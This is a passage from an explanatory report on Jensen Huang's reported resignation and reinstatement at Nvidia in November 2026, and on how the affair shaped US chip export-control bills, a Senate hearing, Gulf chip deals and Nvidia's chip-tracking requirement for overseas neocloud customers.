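Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and press reports described her as a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. Jensen Huang later testified that he had never given her confidential information and had not believed she was a spy.

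He was away for 11 days. On 22 November Trump called publicly for his return, and the next day the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. The board said it had consulted senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no risk to national security. According to Nvidia, the board had also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls, and it began looking for a chief compliance officer.

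The affair made it harder for Nvidia to resist the bills. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip measures. A week after Huang's resignation, Hancock reported that it had given lawmakers "fresh ammunition". Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass the three bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the defence bill.

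Nvidia's public position had shifted by the hearing on 3 December. Banks complained that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his, the Gain AI Act, and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" Scott had given his approval shortly before the hearing began. The scandal probably helped win him over, but it did not create the campaign for tighter controls, because the bills were already part of the defence negotiations four months before the scandal broke.

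Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scott's opening statement mentioned reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He did not list the UAE. The hearing strengthened the case for checking exports everywhere, but Scott offered no evidence that chips had leaked from Abu Dhabi.

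Huang's absence was too short to have had much effect on deliveries to the Gulf. When he resigned, Nvidia said it expected to meet its commitments to customers without interruption. Before he came back, Soliman told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain were safe because they were based on agreements between governments, though they might slow down without Huang. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also speaking before Huang's return, expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to check more carefully how customers used the chips.

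Winter-Levy's prediction about checks soon proved right. On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking processors, Faisal reported. Neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips, so Core42 could count as one. If it does, Nvidia could require tracking of Core42's chips even if Congress drops the Chip Security Act, and the data would be available for US government audits.
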